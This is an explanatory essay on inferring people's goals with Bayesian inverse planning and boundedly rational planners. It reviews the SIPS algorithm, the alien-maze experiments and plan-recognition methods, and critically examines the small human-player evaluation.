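# Inferring people's goals with a boundedly rational planner when their real planner is unknown

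## Why inferring a goal requires a model of the planner

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. It requires a list of goals the person might have and an assumption about how they get from a goal to a series of actions. The assumption is the hard part, because nobody has a full account of how people plan. The question is therefore whether a simplified planner, one that pursues its goal sensibly but can't compute very much, is similar enough to a human's for us to infer people's goals correctly.

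Suppose a woman is in an office corridor with a storeroom at one end and the reception desk fifteen steps away at the other. The storeroom has a toolbox in it, and its key hangs at the desk beside the staff's post. She starts five steps from the desk, walks ten steps to the storeroom, tries the handle, finds the door locked, and then walks to the desk for the key. She had locked the door herself the night before, so she had the information she needed but didn't think of it.

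Most onlookers who saw her try the handle would infer that she wanted the toolbox rather than her post. That inference depends on the belief that people forget about locks. An onlooker who thought she planned perfectly couldn't tell which she wanted, because a perfect planner would have gone to the desk first in either case.

### Bayes' rule for goals

In this literature, a *goal* is the state of affairs a person is trying to bring about, drawn from a set of possibilities the observer considers. A *reward function* gives a numerical score to states and actions. It is more general than a goal because it can also represent other preferences, such as a dislike of long walks. A goal can be written as a reward function that rewards only reaching that goal. The *planner* is the process that turns a goal or reward function into actions.

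Bayes' rule ties the three together:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{planner}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

The last term, the prior, is the probability the observer assigned to each goal before seeing any actions. The middle term is the probability of the observed actions if the person had that goal and planned in the assumed way. The observer multiplies the two terms for each goal and rescales the results to sum to one. This gives the posterior, the probability of each goal given the observed actions.

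Suppose a person is equally likely to want the toolbox or their post, and that 60% of people who want the toolbox would head straight for the storeroom without thinking of the lock, while 2% of people who want their post would wander over there. If an observer sees the person go to the storeroom, the posterior probability that the person wants the toolbox is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.02), or about 97%. These figures are only illustrative, but an observer needs a model of the planner to get probabilities like the 60% and 2%.

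Researchers call this backward reasoning *inverse planning* when the unknown is a goal, and *inverse reinforcement learning* when it is a reward function. In reinforcement learning, the forward problem, a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much of a given reward as it can. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combines prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. A distribution makes sense because several reward functions can account for the same behaviour, as Rawat and Rust (2026) stress in their survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

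### Optimal, noisy and bounded planners

The simplest assumption is that the person plans optimally. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In the corridor example, this assumption fails because the walk to the storeroom has probability zero under both goals, so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. An observer can keep the assumption by adding a goal that makes the walk optimal, such as checking the lock. But such a goal is always available, so the observer can explain every mistake as something the person wanted.

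Most work therefore allows for noise. In the *Boltzmann-rational model* a person evaluates actions correctly and chooses better ones with exponentially higher probability:

$$P(a \mid s, g) \propto \exp(\beta \, Q(s, a, g))$$

Here *s* is the current state (where she stands, whether she holds the key), *a* is an action open to her, and *g* is her goal. *Q(s, a, g)* is the total reward she can expect if she takes that action now and acts well afterwards. If each step has a reward of −1, an action that wastes two steps has a *Q* two units lower than the best action's. *β* sets how reliably she picks the better option. At *β* = 0 she acts at random, and as *β* grows she approaches the optimal planner. At *β* = 2, she is about 7.4 times as likely to take an action as one whose *Q* is one unit lower, and at *β* = 0.5 she is about 1.6 times as likely.

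In the corridor, the best plans for the toolbox and the post both begin with a walk to the desk, so each step towards the storeroom wastes two steps whichever goal she has. The differences in *Q* are therefore the same for both goals, and this formula gives the same probabilities at every value of *β*. The Boltzmann observer still puts the odds at fifty-fifty after she walks ten steps to the storeroom, tries the handle and walks all the way back, and changes them only when she takes the key.

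This corridor was designed to make the effect exact, but the cause isn't specific to it. The model assumes that a person who makes a mistake has already worked out the value of every option and then slipped, and a slip towards the storeroom is no more likely if the person wants something inside it. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same formula by assuming that people choose optimally and only look random because the observer can't see everything they take into account. Neither explanation allows for a person who fails to think something through.

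A *bounded planner* seeks its goal efficiently but can search only a limited number of steps or states. If its goal is the toolbox and it judges progress by distance, it heads for the storeroom, because its search stops before it reaches the lock, whereas if its goal is the post, it goes to the desk. Under this model, her mistake is strong evidence that she wants the toolbox. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a planner of this kind, which searches a little, acts and searches again. The paper also notes that the older assumptions require the observer to solve the planning problem in full for every goal the person might have, which is infeasible outside small problems.

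The idea of a boundedly rational planner comes from the economist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he wanted to replace the all-knowing "economic man" with a chooser who has the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. (The name "bounded rationality" followed in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Bounded Rationality*.) Simon used the example of chess, where sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each player, allow roughly 10<sup>24</sup> legal sequences. Instead of considering them all, he picked a move that seemed to lead to a clearly won position, checked the opponent's replies, and dropped the move if one of them spoiled it. He tried this on two positions and examined fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

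### Inverse planning and the alien mazes

Psychologists came to the same backward reasoning by studying how people understand each other. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that we expect others to pursue their desires efficiently, given what they believe, and experiments suggested that infants expect something similar even of moving shapes. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) expressed this expectation mathematically. It modelled the agent as a Boltzmann-rational planner, used Bayes' rule to infer the agent's goal from its actions, and compared the results with human judgements.

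Baker and colleagues open with the example of a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be erratic, she may have changed her mind, or she may have had a letter to post and now be off to her next errand. They turned each explanation into a model. In the first, the agent has a single fixed goal, so detours can only be noise. In the second, the goal can change along the way, and in the third, the agent can make a stop before the final destination. As a check, they added a crude rule based only on the latest movement, in which the inferred goal is whatever the agent moved towards.

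Volunteers at MIT watched a dot, described to them as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze with goals marked A, B and C. In one experiment 16 people rated the goals each time the animation paused. In another, 16 people saw a longer path and rated what the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the last, 23 people saw where an alien had gone before and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. These are the correlations between each model and the human ratings, cross-validated to guard against overfitting:

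| Model of the agent | Goal, as the path unfolds | Goal, in hindsight | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The 0.97 is less impressive given that the crude rule scored 0.96. The models all agreed on most paths and differed only on a few trials, where the latest movement fitted two goals equally well and only the earlier route could separate them. People used the earlier route in those trials. If the wall had a gap and the alien walked around the wall anyway, they thought it less likely that the alien wanted the goal the gap led to, since an alien heading there would have gone through the gap. This inference requires reasoning about how the alien plans, which the crude rule can't do.

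In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model matched people best at *β* = 0.5, which describes a very sloppy agent, while the changing-goal model matched them best at *β* = 2. So the same paths can look like the work of a careless agent with a steady goal or of a fairly careful agent that changes its goal. An observer who is free to adjust both the goal and the planner can explain the same behaviour with different combinations of the two, and a later mathematical proof shows that behaviour alone cannot determine which combination is correct.

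### What it means to get a goal right

The experimenters drew the paths in the alien experiments, so nobody was pursuing a goal. A high correlation therefore means that the model agrees with human onlookers, but it does not show whether either would correctly infer a real person's goal. Baker and colleagues accept this and leave to future work how closely people's intuitive models of action match the mechanisms that produce it.

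The mechanisms people use to plan are still unknown, and an observer sees only their steps, not the thinking between them. Simon found no evidence that people carry out the computations of classical rational choice in situations of any complexity, but he based his own simplifications on everyday observation. We can know that people compute less than the ideal without knowing which shortcuts they take. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that their method did well on human players "even when the planner is unknown", but the observer in their method still assumes a particular planner, which isn't the one the players used. This mismatch is called *planner misspecification*, and the important question is how much it harms goal inference.

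To measure the damage, researchers need *player data*, which are records of people acting towards a goal that the experimenter knows, either because he or she assigned it or because the rules of a game fix it. A model succeeds if it ranks the true goal first or gives it a high probability. *Judge data*, which include the alien ratings, are records of people inferring someone else's goal. They test whether a model infers goals as human onlookers do. Suppose the woman in the corridor wanted her post, but went to the storeroom first because she was lost in thought. A model that inferred she wanted the toolbox would agree with nearly every human judge but be wrong.

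Prediction is a separate matter again. Given a posterior over goals, an observer can work out what the person would do next under each goal, weight each answer by the probability of that goal, and add them up:

$$P(\text{next actions} \mid \text{past actions}) = \sum_{\text{goal}} P(\text{next actions} \mid \text{goal}) \, P(\text{goal} \mid \text{past actions})$$

But an observer can predict actions well without inferring a goal. A receptionist who has seen the woman make the same detour every Monday can predict next Monday's detour without knowing what is in the storeroom. In machine learning, this is called imitation learning, which Rawat and Rust describe as copying a decision rule from examples without assuming that the actions were good. It can fail when circumstances change. If the door no longer has a lock, the receptionist still expects a trip to the desk, while someone who knows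 that the woman wants the toolbox expects her to walk straight in. Knowing the goal isn't always enough either, since an observer can be certain that she wants the toolbox and have no idea whether she'll remember the key this time.

The distinction matters for machines meant to help people. Engineers use inverse reinforcement learning when they can't write down the reward themselves, and Rawat and Rust give the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The engineers infer a reward function from human demonstrations and then train the machine to maximise it, so any error in the inference becomes part of the machine's goal. In the corridor, a helper that assumed optimal planning might conclude that the woman likes visiting locked doors and keep the way to them clear, when it would be more useful to bring her the key. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which 18-month-olds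 offered help to adults whose plans had just failed. The researchers want machines to offer the same kind of help, and never to treat a person's failure to reach a goal as proof that the person didn't want it.

A machine can also make the opposite mistake. Some people take a longer route because they like the walk, and a machine that attributes every detour to limited planning will keep steering them back to the shorter one.

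## A planner that searches a little, acts and searches again

The bounded planner that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed in 2020 carries out each short plan without error, so all its mistakes come from how it searches.

Their main examples come from a small computer game, Doors, Keys & Gems, in which a player walks through a maze to collect a red, yellow or blue gem. Locked doors block some passages, and each key works only once. A player who uses a key on the wrong door may never reach the gem, so the game is useful for studying irreversible mistakes.

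### One round of planning

The planner starts by drawing a search budget, written *η*, which is the number of states it may examine before it has to act. A state here is a full description of the situation: where the player stands, which keys they hold, which doors are open. The budget comes from a negative binomial distribution with two parameters, *r* and *q*. After each state the planner carries on with probability *q*, and it ends the search the *r*-th time that it fails to carry on. The average budget is therefore

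$$\frac{r\,q}{1-q} = \frac{2 \times 0.95}{0.05} = 38$$

for the values *r* = 2 and *q* = 0.95 that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used in their main experiments. Individual budgets vary a lot around that average. The most likely values are 18 and 19, about half of all budgets are 32 or lower, and roughly one in thirty is above 100. With *r* = 1 the most likely budget would be zero. The researchers wanted a planner that rarely makes a very long plan, which takes too much effort, or a very short one, which is of little use.

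The planner spends this budget on a noisy version of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of the states it could examine next and scores each of them:

$$f(s,g) = c(s) + h(s,g)$$

The first term, *c(s)*, is the cost of the path from the current position to state *s*. The second, *h(s, g)*, is the heuristic, a quick estimate of how far *s* still is from the goal. Ordinary A* always examines the state with the lowest *f*. The noisy version picks at random, with a preference for low scores:

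$$P_{\text{expand}}(s) \propto \exp(-f(s,g)/\gamma)$$

Suppose the list holds two states, one with *f* = 6 and one with *f* = 7. At *γ* = 0.5 the better state is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as the other, so the search examines it 88% of the time. At *γ* = 0.1 the ratio is e¹⁰, so the search examines the worse state about once in 22,000 draws. The main experiments used *γ* = 0.1, so almost all the randomness comes from the budget and from ties. Ties are common in a maze because, when the heuristic is distance, a step towards the goal adds one to *c* and subtracts one from *h*, leaving *f* unchanged.

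When the budget runs out, the route to the last state the planner selected becomes its plan. The planner follows this partial plan without searching further until the plan ends or it reaches a state the plan doesn't cover. Then it draws a new budget and searches again from its current state.

In the corridor example, the woman who wants the toolbox starts ten steps from the storeroom and five from the desk, and her heuristic is her distance to the storeroom. Every position between her and the storeroom has *f* = 10. The first step towards the desk has *f* = 12, and the desk itself has *f* = 20. Her search therefore reaches the storeroom door, which she can't get through without the key, before it explores towards the desk. If the budget runs out within about the first eleven states, she sets off towards the storeroom. With *r* = 2 and *q* = 0.95, that happens about one time in eight. Finding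 a complete plan, which includes getting the key, takes about 32 states, and about half of budgets are at least that large.

Bayes' rule only compares how likely her behaviour is under each goal, so a mistake with a one-in-eight chance under one goal can still settle the question if it is far less likely under the other. If she wants her post at the desk, a search guided by distance to the desk has about a one in 500 million chance of sending her first step away from it at *γ* = 0.1.

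### Tracking goals and plans together

With a planner of this kind, the posterior for a goal has to add up every plan the person might have formed on the way:

$$P(g \mid o_{1:t}) \propto P(g) \sum_{s,\,a,\,p}\ \prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1} P(o_{\tau+1} \mid s_{\tau+1})\, P(s_{\tau+1} \mid s_\tau, a_\tau)\, P(a_\tau \mid s_\tau, p_\tau)\, P(p_\tau \mid s_\tau, p_{\tau-1}, g)$$

The factors are easier to understand when read from right to left. Given the goal *g*, the person keeps or extends the plan *p* and takes the planned action *a*, which moves the world to a new state *s*. The observer then gets a view *o* of that state, which may be imperfect. Nobody can compute this sum exactly unless the world is very small. Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), the algorithm in the 2020 paper, approximates it with a particle filter, which keeps a limited collection of weighted hypotheses and updates them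 as observations arrive.

Each hypothesis pairs one goal with one plan, for example "she wants the blue gem and is on her way to the left-hand key". With three gems and ten hypotheses per gem, SIPS begins with thirty hypotheses of equal weight. At each time step, every hypothesis predicts where the player will be next. If its plan already covers that step, the prediction needs no new planning. The algorithm calls the planner, with a freshly drawn budget, only when the plan has run out or doesn't fit the hypothesised state. Because the person is assumed to plan in short stretches, the observer can do so too, and never has to solve the whole maze for every gem.

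The algorithm then multiplies each weight by the probability of the actual observation given the predicted state. The 2020 experiments assumed that measurement errors in position had a standard deviation of a quarter of a square, and that each true-or-false fact, such as whether one block is on top of another, had a 5% chance of error. A hypothesis that puts the player one square away from the observed position therefore has its weight reduced by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, relative to one that has the position right.

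After a few steps, most of the weight sits on a handful of hypotheses. When the collection becomes too lopsided, SIPS *resamples* it, copying high-weight hypotheses and dropping low-weight ones. This can remove a goal that may later turn out to be the right one, so the full algorithm also revises its hypotheses in a step called rejuvenation. One kind of revision proposes a goal close to the player's current position and draws a new series of plans for it. The other picks a moment near where a hypothesis stopped matching the player's moves and plans again from there. The algorithm uses a standard acceptance rule, Metropolis–Hastings, to decide whether each revision replaces the original, so that the collection still approximates the posterior.

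Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that this revision step is necessary for badly flawed and failed plans, but that it is hard to tune and slows the program down. They used it, with thirty hypotheses per goal, in their worked examples of backtracking and failure, but left it out and used ten hypotheses per goal when they measured accuracy. The accuracy figures therefore come from a different version of the algorithm than the examples that best show the idea.

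In Doors, Keys & Gems, SIPS examined about 2,100 states per problem. The Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning method that the researchers used for comparison examined 250,000 and still had no usable solution to the maze. State counts are a fairer measure than running times here because the two programs ran in different languages on different computers.

### One detour, two conclusions

Plan recognition, an older field in which programs infer a plan and its goal from part of the plan, has a cheaper way to deal with imperfect behaviour: count how much the person's path costs beyond the minimum. In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, introduced a probabilistic form of the idea. Their own method of the year before had ruled out every goal for which the observed actions fitted no optimal plan, so one wasted step could eliminate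 all the candidates. The new version runs an ordinary planning program twice for each goal *G*, once to find the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions *O* and once to find the cheapest that doesn't. The difference between the two costs gives the odds:

$$\frac{P(O \mid G)}{P(\text{not } O \mid G)} = \exp\!\big(-\beta\,[\,\text{cost}(G, O) - \text{cost}(G, \text{not } O)\,]\big)$$

In their example, an agent wanders across a grid with six possible destinations. After six steps, the cheapest plan for destination A that includes those steps costs about 11.2, and the cheapest that avoids them costs about 8.1. The gap for destination C is only 0.8. With *β* = 1, the steps have a probability of 4% if the agent wants A and 30% if it wants C.

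Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a simpler form for their own comparison. They took the steps so far, added the shortest way to finish, and compared the total with the shortest plan from the start:

$$P(\text{path} \mid g) \propto \exp(-\beta \times \text{wasted steps})$$

The two forms can give different results. Suppose an agent's first move is up, and three goals lie above it, one of them straight overhead. The move is on a shortest path to each goal, so the simpler form doesn't distinguish between them. Ramírez and Geffner's form favours the goal straight overhead, because only that goal would have required a longer path if the agent had avoided the move. Both forms treat near-optimal behaviour as evidence for a goal, an assumption that *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) describes as the rationality of the agent.

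Here is a made-up case in which that assumption leads the observer to the wrong conclusion. A person stands in a passage. Treasure A is behind a locked door some way ahead, and the key is some way behind them. Treasure B is down a side turning one step ahead. The person walks three steps forward, past the turning, then two steps back to it. If they want A, they need one more step to get back to where they started, and will have wasted six steps. If they want B, they have wasted four steps, two past the turning and two back.

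With *β* = 1, the extra-cost likelihood favours B over A by e⁻⁴ to e⁻⁶, or about 7 to 1. A Boltzmann-rational model with *β* = 1 and a cost of one per step gives the same odds. Only the first step distinguishes the two goals, because it was right for B and wrong for A. The overshoot that followed was equally wrong for both goals, and the return was equally right for both.

Suppose the observer instead assumes a bounded planner that judges progress by distance. If its goal is A, it can easily start towards the door, reach the end of a short plan, search again and find that it needs the key. This might produce the observed detour with probability 0.3. If its goal is B, it has little reason to walk past a turning one step away, so the probability might be 0.05. The odds are then 6 to 1 in favour of A. From the same five steps and equal priors, one observer gives B a probability of 88% and the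 other gives A a probability of 86%.

The person's next steps would bring the first observer round, but slowly:

| The person now stands | Wasted if A | Wasted if B | Odds from extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the turning to B | 6 | 4 | 7 to 1 for B |
| One step past it, towards the key | 6 | 6 | Even |
| Two steps past it | 6 | 8 | 7 to 1 for A |

The values 0.3 and 0.05 are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on them. If people overshot side turnings as often as they forgot keys, the observer would learn nothing from the detour. In SIPS, these probabilities are outputs of the simulated planner, so they depend on its budget, its search noise and above all its heuristic.

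### Turning back and getting stuck

Whether the noise is in planning or in acting matters most when a person turns around. Under action noise, each move is chosen separately with some randomness, so a person who wants the yellow gem may go back the way they came by chance, and the observer has no strong reason to abandon yellow as the goal. Under planning noise, the person turns around because one plan has ended and a new search for a way to their goal has produced a plan that leads back. The observer can then consider which goals would make a new search lead that way, and often only one does.

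In one maze from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the player picks up a key, passes a second one, opens a door, and then goes back for the second key, which is needed to reach the blue gem. SIPS rates the yellow gem as more likely until the player turns back, then switches to blue. The Boltzmann-rational observer shifts only gradually. The extra-cost observer is the slowest, because forgetting the key has made every remaining route to the blue gem much longer than the best possible route, and the player has to walk back many steps before the evidence outweighs that. On a similar path, the extra-cost observer briefly rates even the red gem as more likely than the blue one, which was the actual goal.

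The gap is wider when a mistake can't be undone. In another maze, the player ignores two keys at the bottom and uses their only key on the first door in front of the blue gem. More doors block the way, and the player can no longer reach any gem. SIPS infers that the goal is the blue gem as the player turns towards the first door, and it doesn't change that inference afterwards. Its heuristic treats positions near the blue gem as promising, so the simulated planner often makes the same mistake when its goal is the blue gem, and rarely when it has another goal.

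Neither of the other methods can represent this. The extra-cost formula needs a way to complete the path to a gem. When no gem can be reached, it assigns each one a probability of one third, even though it had already ruled out red. In a second failed maze, where the player could still reach the yellow gem, it left yellow as the only possible goal. The Boltzmann-rational observer rated red most likely both before and after the mistake. When no gem can be reached, every action has the same value under every goal, so further moves give no information about which gem the player wanted.

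Part of the Boltzmann model's trouble in these mazes comes from how the researchers set it up. They gave the agent a reward only on arrival and discounted it by 10% for each step of delay. With their noise setting for these examples, when the gem is five steps away, a right move is about 1.8 times as likely as one that wastes two steps. When the gem is twenty steps away, it is only about 1.1 times as likely. Moves towards a nearby gem therefore count as stronger evidence, which is why the red gem's probability rose early on. A fixed penalty per step, as in the corridor, would remove that effect, although it wouldn't help with dead ends. The researchers also chose these paths to show backtracking and failure. On the larger set of computer-generated paths, where final mistakes were mostly impossible, the extra-cost method generally ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS did, but it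 needed much more computation.

Planning noise has its own limitation because it doesn't account for accidental key presses. If a player presses the wrong key and immediately corrects it, they end up two moves behind where the correct hypothesis about their plan expects them to be. That hypothesis then keeps predicting positions ahead of the player and loses weight at every step, unless the revision step repairs it.

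Later versions of the model allow for random errors in choosing actions. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) models a person who does a limited, deterministic search and then chooses among actions by the Boltzmann formula. The formula uses the values estimated by that search, not the true values, so the person can still be wrong in a way that depends on the goal. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) also applies the Boltzmann formula to estimated plan costs. In such models an observer can again attribute a reversal to chance, and *β* affects how readily they do so.

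### What the observer has to supply

SIPS infers goals and plans, but the researcher must first give it the rules of the world. These are written in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a notation that lists the facts describing a state and, for each action, what must be true beforehand and what the action changes. The simulated person plans with those same rules. If the woman in the corridor had never known about the lock, she would have walked to the storeroom just as she did when she forgot it, so SIPS would attribute both walks to a short search. The difference can matter to someone who wants to help her, because she needs only a reminder if she forgot the lock but an explanation if she never knew about it. A related algorithm in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) infers beliefs together with goals, rewards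 and costs, though it takes its path costs from complete A* searches.

The heuristic matters most among these choices because it determines which mistakes the observer expects. If the woman's heuristic counted the trip for the key, the planner would send her to the desk even with a tiny budget, and the observer again couldn't explain her walk to the storeroom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose a heuristic for each type of problem. In mazes they mostly used Manhattan distance, the number of horizontal and vertical steps to the goal, ignoring walls. For the example in which the player wastes the only key, they used a distance that accounts for walls but ignores doors. For stacking blocks and for attacks on computer servers, they used an estimate that ignores the ways one action can undo another's effects. These are sensible guesses about what people overlook, but the algorithm doesn't learn them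 from anyone's behaviour.

The researcher also has to list the possible goals. The 2020 experiments used between three and twenty, all of them final goals rather than steps towards something else, and the paper names both restrictions as limitations. If a person's real goal isn't on the list, they will still appear to want one of the listed goals.

The 2024 model relaxes this. Its test is Block Words, a game in which one person stacks lettered blocks and an onlooker guesses the word. Nine to eleven blocks can spell hundreds of English words, too many to simulate a planner for each one at every move. So the model uses statistics about which letters tend to follow which to propose a few words that would complete what is already on the table, then checks them by inverse planning. If someone puts *i* on top of *nk*, for example, the model might propose "pink". If they then put *t* on top of the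 *p*, "pink" is still a natural completion of the letters, but a person spelling it would be unlikely to bury the block they needed next, so the inverse-planning step drops it.

With only two hypotheses at a time, this method took 0.08 seconds per move, compared with 7.3 seconds for a version that considered every possible word. It also gave the true word slightly more probability on average (0.18 compared with 0.15). The experimenters chose the words and arranged the moves themselves, so the result is about the computation needed to search through many goals, not how well the planner fits real players.

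Other researchers have widened the range of goals further. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a method for robots that learn from a few demonstrations, writes each candidate goal as a short Python program, which can include subgoals and their order, and still tests it against a boundedly rational planner. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) compares its approach with one called GOOD, which allows any goal that can be put into words. GOOD uses only dialogue and has no explicit planner. It asks a language model to play the user under each candidate goal and uses the resulting probabilities in Bayes' rule, so the assumption about how people pursue their goals is inside the language model, where it is hard to inspect.

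## Testing the model on human puzzle players

The first version of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' 2020 paper measured accuracy only on computer-generated paths. The imperfect paths came from the same bounded planner, with the same settings, that SIPS then assumed when inferring the goals. A conference reviewer called this circular, comparing it to drawing data from a statistical model, fitting the same model to the data, and concluding that no other model is needed. Another reviewer asked whether SIPS could infer the goals of real people. The researchers responded with tests on mismatched planners and on five human players, and they based their claim about unknown planners on those tests.

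### Thirty puzzles each

The players were pilot subjects from MIT. In Doors, Keys & Gems, each played five mazes three times, once for each gem. In Block Words, each played three starting layouts five times, once for each of five words. Each game therefore produced 15 sequences of moves per player and 75 in total. A script showed the player a picture of the starting position, a written description of the goal and a list of keys for the available moves. The picture changed after each key press until the player reached the goal or gave up. Because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assigned the goals, they knew the true goal for every sequence.

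SIPS then inferred the goals as if its own planner had produced the moves, with an average search budget of 38 states. For its heuristic it used Manhattan distance in the mazes and, in Block Words, the estimate that ignores how one action can undo another. This is its Top-1 accuracy three quarters of the way through each sequence:

| Who produced the moves | Mazes (3 goals) | Block Words (5 goals) |
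|---|---|---|
| Human players | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| The bounded planner SIPS assumes | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Optimal agents | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Boltzmann-rational agents | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| (Guessing at random) | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The human scores correspond to 59 correct answers out of 75 for the mazes and 55 out of 75 for Block Words. If all the sequences were independent, the usual 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 0.69 to 0.88 for the mazes and 0.63 to 0.83 for Block Words.

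They aren't independent, because each player contributed 15 of them. If one player always takes tidy routes and another always wanders, SIPS will tend to be right about most of the tidy player's sequences and wrong about many of the wanderer's. A sixteenth sequence from the tidy player would then tell us much less than a first sequence from somebody new. Statisticians allow for this by shrinking the sample:

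$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{75}{1 + 14\rho}$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation between results for two sequences by the same person. The paper reports only totals, so readers can't calculate *ρ* from it. At *ρ* = 0.1, the 75 sequences give about as much information as 31 independent ones, and the margins grow to about 14 and 16 points. At *ρ* = 0.3, they give about as much as 14, and the margins are over 20 points. Five people are also too few to show how much people differ. All five played the same mazes and layouts, so a maze that suits SIPS would raise the score for all five of them.

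Even with the widest of these margins, both scores are well above guessing, so SIPS clearly inferred something about the players' goals. The comparisons between rows are much weaker. The scores for the bounded planner are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 sequences per setting and margins of 12 to 16 points. In the mazes, SIPS scored 6 points higher on people than on the bounded planner, which could easily be chance. In Block Words, it scored 14 points lower on people. That difference is about 1.7 standard errors, which falls short of the usual threshold even before allowing for repeated players.

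The bounded planner's score also varies within the paper. For Block Words with matched settings, it is 0.87 in the main table and two appendix tables, 0.80 and 0.77 in two other appendix tables, and 0.97 in the table of accuracy on imperfect paths. For the mazes, it ranges from 0.70 to 0.83. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't explain the differences, but SIPS relies on random sampling, so separate runs would probably give somewhat different results. Depending on which figure one uses, accuracy on people in Block Words was 4 to 24 points below accuracy on the matched planner.

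### Did the players make mistakes?

SIPS scored 0.80 in both games on agents that made no mistakes. If the five players mostly took short, sensible routes, we'd expect scores like the ones SIPS got on their data whether or not people make mistakes the way a bounded planner does. After seeing the new results, a reviewer of the paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked whether the players had backtracked and made mistakes or whether the puzzles were simple enough for them to plan almost perfectly. The published paper doesn't settle the question, and gives no path lengths, no count of wrong turns and no separate score for the sequences that contained a wrong turn.

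Mistakes may have been rare. Each player saw the same maze three times and the same block layout five times, so they could learn from earlier attempts. According to the appendix, the script recorded a sequence once the player had achieved the goal. Players could end a task if, for example, the goal was no longer achievable. The main text reports 30 sequences per player, which is also the number of tasks. If the appendix and the main text are both accurate, every task ended in success, either because nobody got stuck or because those who did started again. The data would then contain no irreversible failures, although inferring goals from failures was one of the main reasons for building SIPS.

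If the researchers did discard some failed attempts, the remaining sequences would probably be easier to interpret than people's actual behavior. For example, the test may not include any players who used their only key on the wrong door and quit, which is when a helper would most need to know their goal. The accuracy tests also left out the revision step that SIPS needs for badly flawed plans.

The timing of the measurement also matters, because three quarters of the way to the goal, a player will often be walking straight towards the gem or may have much of the word on the table. Guessing the nearest gem might work well by then. In the alien mazes, a rule based only on the latest movement came close to the full model, but the 2020 paper doesn't report results for a simple rule of this kind, or accuracy on the human sequences at earlier points.

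SIPS's low score on Boltzmann-rational agents in the mazes shows that it has trouble with stray steps, which it has no way to treat as accidents. If these agents' reward shrinks by 10% per step, as it did for the Boltzmann observer, they stray mostly when the gem is far away. At their noise setting of 50 and twenty steps from the gem, they are only about three times as likely to make a correct move as one that wastes two steps. Five steps from the gem, they are hundreds of times as likely. The human players' higher score suggests that they strayed less, but it doesn't show whether they planned like SIPS or just planned well.

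### Other methods on the same kinds of puzzle

The researchers compared SIPS with other methods only on computer-generated paths, so nobody knows how those methods would have done on the human sequences. The results on the computer-generated paths give some reason to think that at least one of them would have done better than SIPS. This is the Top-1 accuracy of each method on imperfect paths, again three quarters of the way through. In Taxi, a taxi carries a passenger across a grid, and in the intrusion task, an attacker targets computer servers.

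| Method | Taxi | Mazes | Block Words | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPS | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Extra cost over the optimal plan | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boltzmann-rational, given the paths in advance | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Boltzmann-rational, without them | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.05 |

The extra-cost method came first in all four worlds. The Boltzmann-rational method did well only in Taxi, the smallest world, unless Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it advance information about which states the paths would pass through. They call that version an oracle and include it as a benchmark, since no real observer could use it.

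SIPS's own planner generated the paths, so it's odd that anything beat SIPS. When an observer assumes the right planner and applies Bayes' rule exactly, no other method can have higher Top-1 accuracy on average. So part of the shortfall probably comes from SIPS's approximate computation, which tracks only ten hypotheses per goal. This also makes the human results harder to interpret. SIPS got a quarter of the players' goals wrong, perhaps because its planner differs from theirs, or perhaps because it didn't simulate enough plans.

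The extra-cost scores make that method look better than it is, though. On an optimal path, the true goal has no wasted steps, so other goals can at best tie with it. Halfway through the optimal Taxi paths, the method scored a perfect 1.00 but gave the true goal an average probability of only 0.36, barely above one in three. With *β* = 1, the setting in the paper's worked examples, a goal that leads two others by even one step gets a probability of at least 0.58. Most of those cases must therefore have been ties, and ties must have counted as correct. The researchers warn that high Top-1 accuracy may hide a poorly calibrated posterior. Halfway through the imperfect maze paths, SIPS did better than the method, with a Top-1 accuracy of 0.75 against 0.70 and an average probability for the true goal of 0.51 against 0.38.

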